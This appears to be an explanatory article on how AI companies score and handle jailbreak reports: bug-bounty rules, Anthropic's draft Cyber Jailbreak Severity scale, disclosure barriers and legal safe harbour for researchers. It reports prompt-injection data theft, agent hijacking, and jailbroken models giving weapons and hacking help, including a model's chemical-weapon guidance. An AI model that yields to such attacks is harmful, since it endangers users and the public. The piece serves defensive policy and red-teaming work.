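In its severity guide for AI, Microsoft rates vulnerabilities by what an attacker can do to someone else. An attack that uses planted text to steal another user's data is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, as with EchoLeak, and less severe if the victim has to take part.

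OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, accepts reports of planted text that hijacks a victim's agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold saves engineers from investigating chance failures, but it could also exclude serious flaws. If a criminal emails 1,000 employees an attack that works 10% of the time, about 100 of them will lose data.

Anthropic runs two programmes for reporting jailbreaks, with different rules. Researchers reporting jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anyone may report a hacking jailbreak of Fable 5 without an NDA, and may publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, but this programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the hacking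 programme after the government forced Fable 5 offline. Neither programme covers every trick. For example, Anthropic does not try to stop users from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, which it publishes anyway.

Most of these rules depend on whether an output lets someone access another person's data or act in their name. The exceptions are jailbreaks that could help a user seriously harm people outside the system, who have no account for a security team to protect.

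The companies use the word "vulnerability" more broadly among themselves. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, agreed to share information about dangers in their models. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists jailbreaks under vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws. Google's bounty, however, does not reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks.

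### Four scores and a level

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July 2026. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do the same | Output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
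| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization measure different kinds of skill. A jailbreak that produces work good enough to impress professional hackers, but takes an expert in language models to operate, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers capability gain, because an attacker who has to find one working exploit among 50 broken ones still supplies much of the expertise.

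The assessor adds the four scores, and a table converts the total into a provisional level. Anthropic wants each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores suits such a scale if each score is roughly logarithmic, because adding logarithms multiplies the quantities they represent. Suppose every extra point on any axis triples the risk. A jailbreak with 5 points would then be 3⁵ = 243 times as risky as one with none, and one with 6 points would be 729 times as risky.

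Under the draft, scoring stops when a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. With a plain sum, a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new could still get a high total from the other three axes if everyone knew the technique and it worked at once on every task.

For all other jailbreaks, the provisional level is a minimum. The assessor may raise it but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of grounds for doing so:

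- One output is severe enough by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The provider has no way to stop the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with another unfixed one.

The first of these corrects a problem that Howard and colleagues saw in their own totals for Windows, where opposite weaknesses could produce the same number. Suppose two jailbreaks each total 6. One scores 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth and 1 on each of the other two axes, while the other scores 1, 1, 2 and 2. If the first exposed a single flaw in software that half the world's servers run, the assessor can raise its level.

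### The same behaviour, scored in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the rule about zero capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j component that many Java programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a short piece of text. Engineers around the world rushed to fix the flaw when it became public in December 2021.

In two of the draft's examples, somebody jailbreaks an imaginary model in December 2021 and gets it to find Log4Shell, which no other tool can yet do. The attacker gains a way into a vast number of servers, so the jailbreak is severe. In a third example, the same thing happens today, when every common security scanner detects Log4Shell. The attacker gains nothing, so the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

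Log4Shell has had a CVSS score of 10.0 since 2021, because CVSS rates the damage a flaw allows on an affected server, and that damage hasn't changed. A CJS level rates what a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already had, so a jailbreak can be rated harmless even if it gets a model to find one of the worst flaws on record.

By the same reasoning, the technique that prompted the scale would probably be CJS-0, since weaker models could match everything in Amazon's report. But its level may depend on which examples a researcher happens to report first, unless assessors also test the technique on harder tasks.

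### Problems with a moving baseline

Measuring against existing tools keeps companies from treating every broken rule as an emergency. But a level can go out of date as soon as someone releases a stronger public model, so a useful record would need a date and a list of the comparison tools.

The baseline is also hard to measure. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, report a Scale AI test with 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The leading model with downloadable weights gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time. Every closed model from a leading company stayed under 16%, and two of them were under 1%. An attacker who already has the downloadable model may therefore gain little by jailbreaking a closed one, although the percentages don't show whether its forbidden answers were as good as a stronger model's would have been.

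A moving baseline could even lead an assessor to dismiss jailbreaks in every company's model. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, and each model has a jailbreak that enables the same attack. If the assessor counts the other four jailbroken models among the attacker's existing tools, each jailbreak adds no new capability and gets CJS-0. Yet attackers would lose that capability if all five companies fixed their models. The scale needs a rule for this case, such as assessing a shared jailbreak once for all the models it affects.

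Discoverability can also change even if the model doesn't. A technique's score stays lower until the researcher who found it publishes it. This is a reasonable estimate of immediate danger, but secrecy may create false comfort, because someone else can find the same technique independently.

### Who assigns the score, and for which harms?

A provider may be grading its own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers often grade jailbreaks by unpublished rules, and that a top-severity finding at one company may barely interest another. Companies like to advertise how well their models resist attack, so they have a reason to play findings down. A public scale makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. For example, the ban on lowering a provisional level offers little protection if the company can give a jailbreak a 1 for breadth when an outsider would give it a 3.

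Outsiders can estimate the cost of an attack without relying on the provider's judgement. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted. Cost is a good measure of the work an attack takes, but it doesn't measure the damage the answers could do.

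The CJS scale also covers only hacking, so it has no levels for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent. Extending it to a chatbot that encourages a user's despair would make little sense, because that user is the victim and gains no capability.

Even for hacking, the level doesn't account for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot, but a score for the technique alone would be identical. Companies that use the models would have to adjust the score themselves, and Resilient Cyber doubts that most would, because few did so with CVSS scores.

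CVSS has other limitations that a jailbreak scale could repeat. It rates how bad a flaw could be but not whether anyone is exploiting it. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone worked no better than choosing at random. Security teams now often add the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has stopped basing federal deadlines for fixing flaws on CVSS and uses a decision procedure that considers more of the circumstances.

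### The case for a common scale

An imperfect scale could still have helped in June 2026, when officials called Amazon's technique serious and Anthropic called it minor, with no shared definition of either word. With four separate scores, they could have discovered that they disagreed about capability gain, which testers can investigate, and not about how easy the prompt was to type. A company with 300 reported jailbreaks also needs a way to decide which to fix first.

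These benefits depend on people using the same scale, and several already exist. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has been developing one for AI flaws in general, including poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. Its project document, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, argues that CVSS does not adequately capture attacks that manipulate a model through its input. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a third scale, which rates jailbreaks partly by how many models they affect. Resilient Cyber would like the companies' scale to move to an independent body, preferably OWASP. Its author has an interest in this, having helped found the OWASP project, but the argument holds regardless, because few people would trust a severity scale that only software makers controlled.

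Since July, the work has moved to an industry group. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. The system's criteria closely resemble Anthropic's axes for capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization. The approach now has support beyond one company, but the proposal still comes from the companies whose models it would grade.

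The same companies may soon be able to settle such standards through a shared body. In September, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) says it is modelled on the US organisation through which the securities industry regulates brokers. The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 and plan to do so without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the body took charge of severity ratings, they would no longer be left to each company, but the industry would still be rating its own products.

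### Nowhere to send the report

A jailbreak can't be rated on any scale if its finder never reports it. Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks in several models, and Gleave based their August 2026 article partly on experience. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. The two also tried Google's reporting tools, which let users flag an answer as unsafe but don't let them explain the method that produced it.

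Fear of lawsuits may contribute to this silence. A company that records a warning creates evidence that it knew of a danger, which a victim's lawyers could use to argue negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this motive but do not show that it explains any particular case.

OpenAI and Anthropic accept some reports about weapons, but their NDAs can bind researchers indefinitely, even after the company has fixed the problem. It is also unclear whether researchers are allowed to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Moussouris asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

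Some secrecy is necessary, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, because a working jailbreak for weapons information could do great harm before the provider blocks it. They propose that NDAs keep covering full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected companies at any time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want providers to publish their grading rules, accept reports all year and let an independent expert hear appeals.

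In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive each report, grade it and notify every affected company at once. Their model is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. University researchers took a step toward this in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool depends on companies choosing to respond.

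### The risk to researchers

A researcher usually has to break a provider's usage policy to find a jailbreak. In ordinary software security, many companies offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the company's reporting rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from the programmes that offer safe harbour.

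In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that providers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for the research. The promise about accounts matters because a lawsuit is unlikely, while losing an account ends the work immediately. To keep criminals from claiming to be researchers, universities or other independent reviewers could approve people in advance. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, published standard wording that its customers can use to promise to protect good-faith AI research.

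A promise from one company protects researchers only from that company. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, but its policy defines such research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot to test it might therefore need to show that a jailbreak is a vulnerability, even though the provider's bounty rules may not count it as one. The policy also doesn't stop a provider from suing the researcher or closing their account. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by explicitly protecting good-faith tests of a model's safeguards, whether or not the results count as security flaws.
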